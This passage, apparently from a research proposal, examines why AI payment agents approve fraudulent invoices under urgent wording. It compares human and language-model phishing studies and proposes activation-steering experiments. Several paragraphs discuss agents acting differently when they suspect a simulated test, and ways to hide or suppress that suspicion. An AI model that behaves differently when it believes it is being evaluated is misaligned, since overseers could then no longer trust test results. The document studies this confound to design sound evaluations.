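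The main danger in the proposed experiment is that urgent emails look more like a test than calm ones do. Suppose the only effect of urgent wording is to make agents more likely to suspect a test, which they do in 40% of urgent runs and 10% of calm ones. If suspicious agents never pay and the others pay 30% of the time, the error rate is 18% for urgent emails and 27% for calm ones. Urgency would seem to protect the agent, but this effect would disappear in a real inbox.

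Excluding the runs in which the agent suspected a test would work in this invented case but not in general. Agents that notice the altered address may be the most likely to suspect a test, so this would remove the most observant agents, perhaps more from one condition than another.

A better experiment would vary how strongly the agents suspect that the inbox is simulated. Researchers could tell a random half of the agents that it is and tell the rest nothing. If urgency has the same effect in both halves, suspicion is unlikely to explain it. Researchers could also make the simulation harder to spot by placing a single fraudulent request in a long, otherwise ordinary day of work.

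Experiments on people have a similar problem. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), which describes a system that warns people during scam calls, told participants in advance for ethical reasons that they might encounter a scam, and they were highly suspicious from the start.

### The same emails for people

Existing comparisons between people and language models usually measure different things in each. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) measured how often people clicked on emails sent to 112 participants. Between 19% and 28% clicked on generic phishing emails, and between 30% and 44% on emails written by GPT-4. For four language models, the study instead tested whether they could detect the intention behind phishing emails.

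*Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) has the same difficulty. In that study, 54% of people clicked on emails written entirely by AI, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected phishing with 97.25% accuracy and no false alarms on 381 emails. But the people were deciding whether to follow a link, and the model was looking for fraud. The false-alarm result is also weak because only 18 of the 381 emails were legitimate, according to an earlier version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). A model that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate emails would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 18 right.

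Comparing results from different sets of emails can also be misleading. The first row below gives the rates for Winokur's participants. The second gives the rates implied by the published averages in *JEV vs. LLMs* (2026), which tested three language models and a specialised system called Jev. Both d′ and c are calculated as if each group were a single judge.

| Judges | Phishing flagged | Genuine flagged | d′ (approx.) | c (approx.) |
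|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 people (Winokur and colleagues) | 75% | 11% | 1.9 | 0.28 |
| Three language models (*JEV vs. LLMs*) | 94% | 42% | 1.8 | −0.70 |

People may be as good as models at recognising phishing and merely more trusting, but differences between the emails could also explain the results. One set may have been harder, or its genuine emails may have looked more suspicious. Winokur and colleagues also trained classifiers on their emails, and the best was right 96.5% of the time, but they did not test a language model. Testing one on the same emails would be an easy first step. *Applying Generative Artificial Intelligence to cognitive models of decision making* uses another public data set, which includes people's judgements of phishing and safe emails, their confidence and the action they recommended.

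Neither data set varies cognitive load or deadlines, so a full comparison needs new participants. They would handle the same payment requests as the agent, with the same sender details, rules and simulated phone. Some would hold eight digits in memory, some would have a short time limit, some would have both, and the rest neither. Winokur and colleagues taught their participants that urgency is a warning sign, but participants in this experiment should not be told that beforehand. Winokur's participants took about an hour to judge 172 emails, so one person could see all 160 scenarios, but splitting them between people would limit fatigue.

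The researchers could then compare how urgent wording changes errors on each request in agents and in people. Imitation predicts that it will raise errors on the same requests in both groups, and lower them on the same requests too. A match across 160 scenarios would be unlikely to be a coincidence.

### Changing the model

Researchers can also change a model's activations directly. Dong and colleagues recorded the activations that accompanied "Yes" and "No" answers to their questions about tools, calculated the direction in which the two sets differed, and added it to the model's activations while it worked on a different benchmark. All five models in the main test became more likely to act. Mistral-Small-24B, for example, went from using a tool in 37% of cases to 55%, while its accuracy fell by 3 points.

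The change was mainly in the criterion, partly because the researchers considered only strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value. Random changes of the same size are an important control because any disturbance might alter behaviour. Of the 16 models, 11 became significantly more likely to act, but only 4 passed both this control and another that removed the influence of related traits such as refusal.

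Researchers could weaken the activations associated with urgency when the payment agent reads an urgent email, and add them when it reads a calm one. If urgency is part of the cause, payments to fraudsters should fall in the first case and rise in the second, and random changes to the activations should have neither effect. If the problem is instead a capacity limit, changing the urgency activations should do little, and reducing the activations linked to Gupta's load score should prevent more of these payments. The same method could weaken a model's representation of being in a test.

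Researchers could look for the source of a model's response to urgency by comparing the same model before and after assistant training, the later stage that teaches it to follow instructions and be helpful. Models are poor at using tools before that stage, so both versions would read a short account of a clerk, the company's rule and the email instead of using tools. Researchers would then measure how much urgent wording raises the probability each version gives to "she pays the invoice" relative to "she phones the supplier".

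If urgency has the same effect before and after assistant training, the model probably learned that response from text. If the effect appears only after assistant training, rewards for being helpful or finishing tasks are a more likely source. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier version predicts what a clerk in a story would do, and the plot of a fraud story often requires the clerk to pay.
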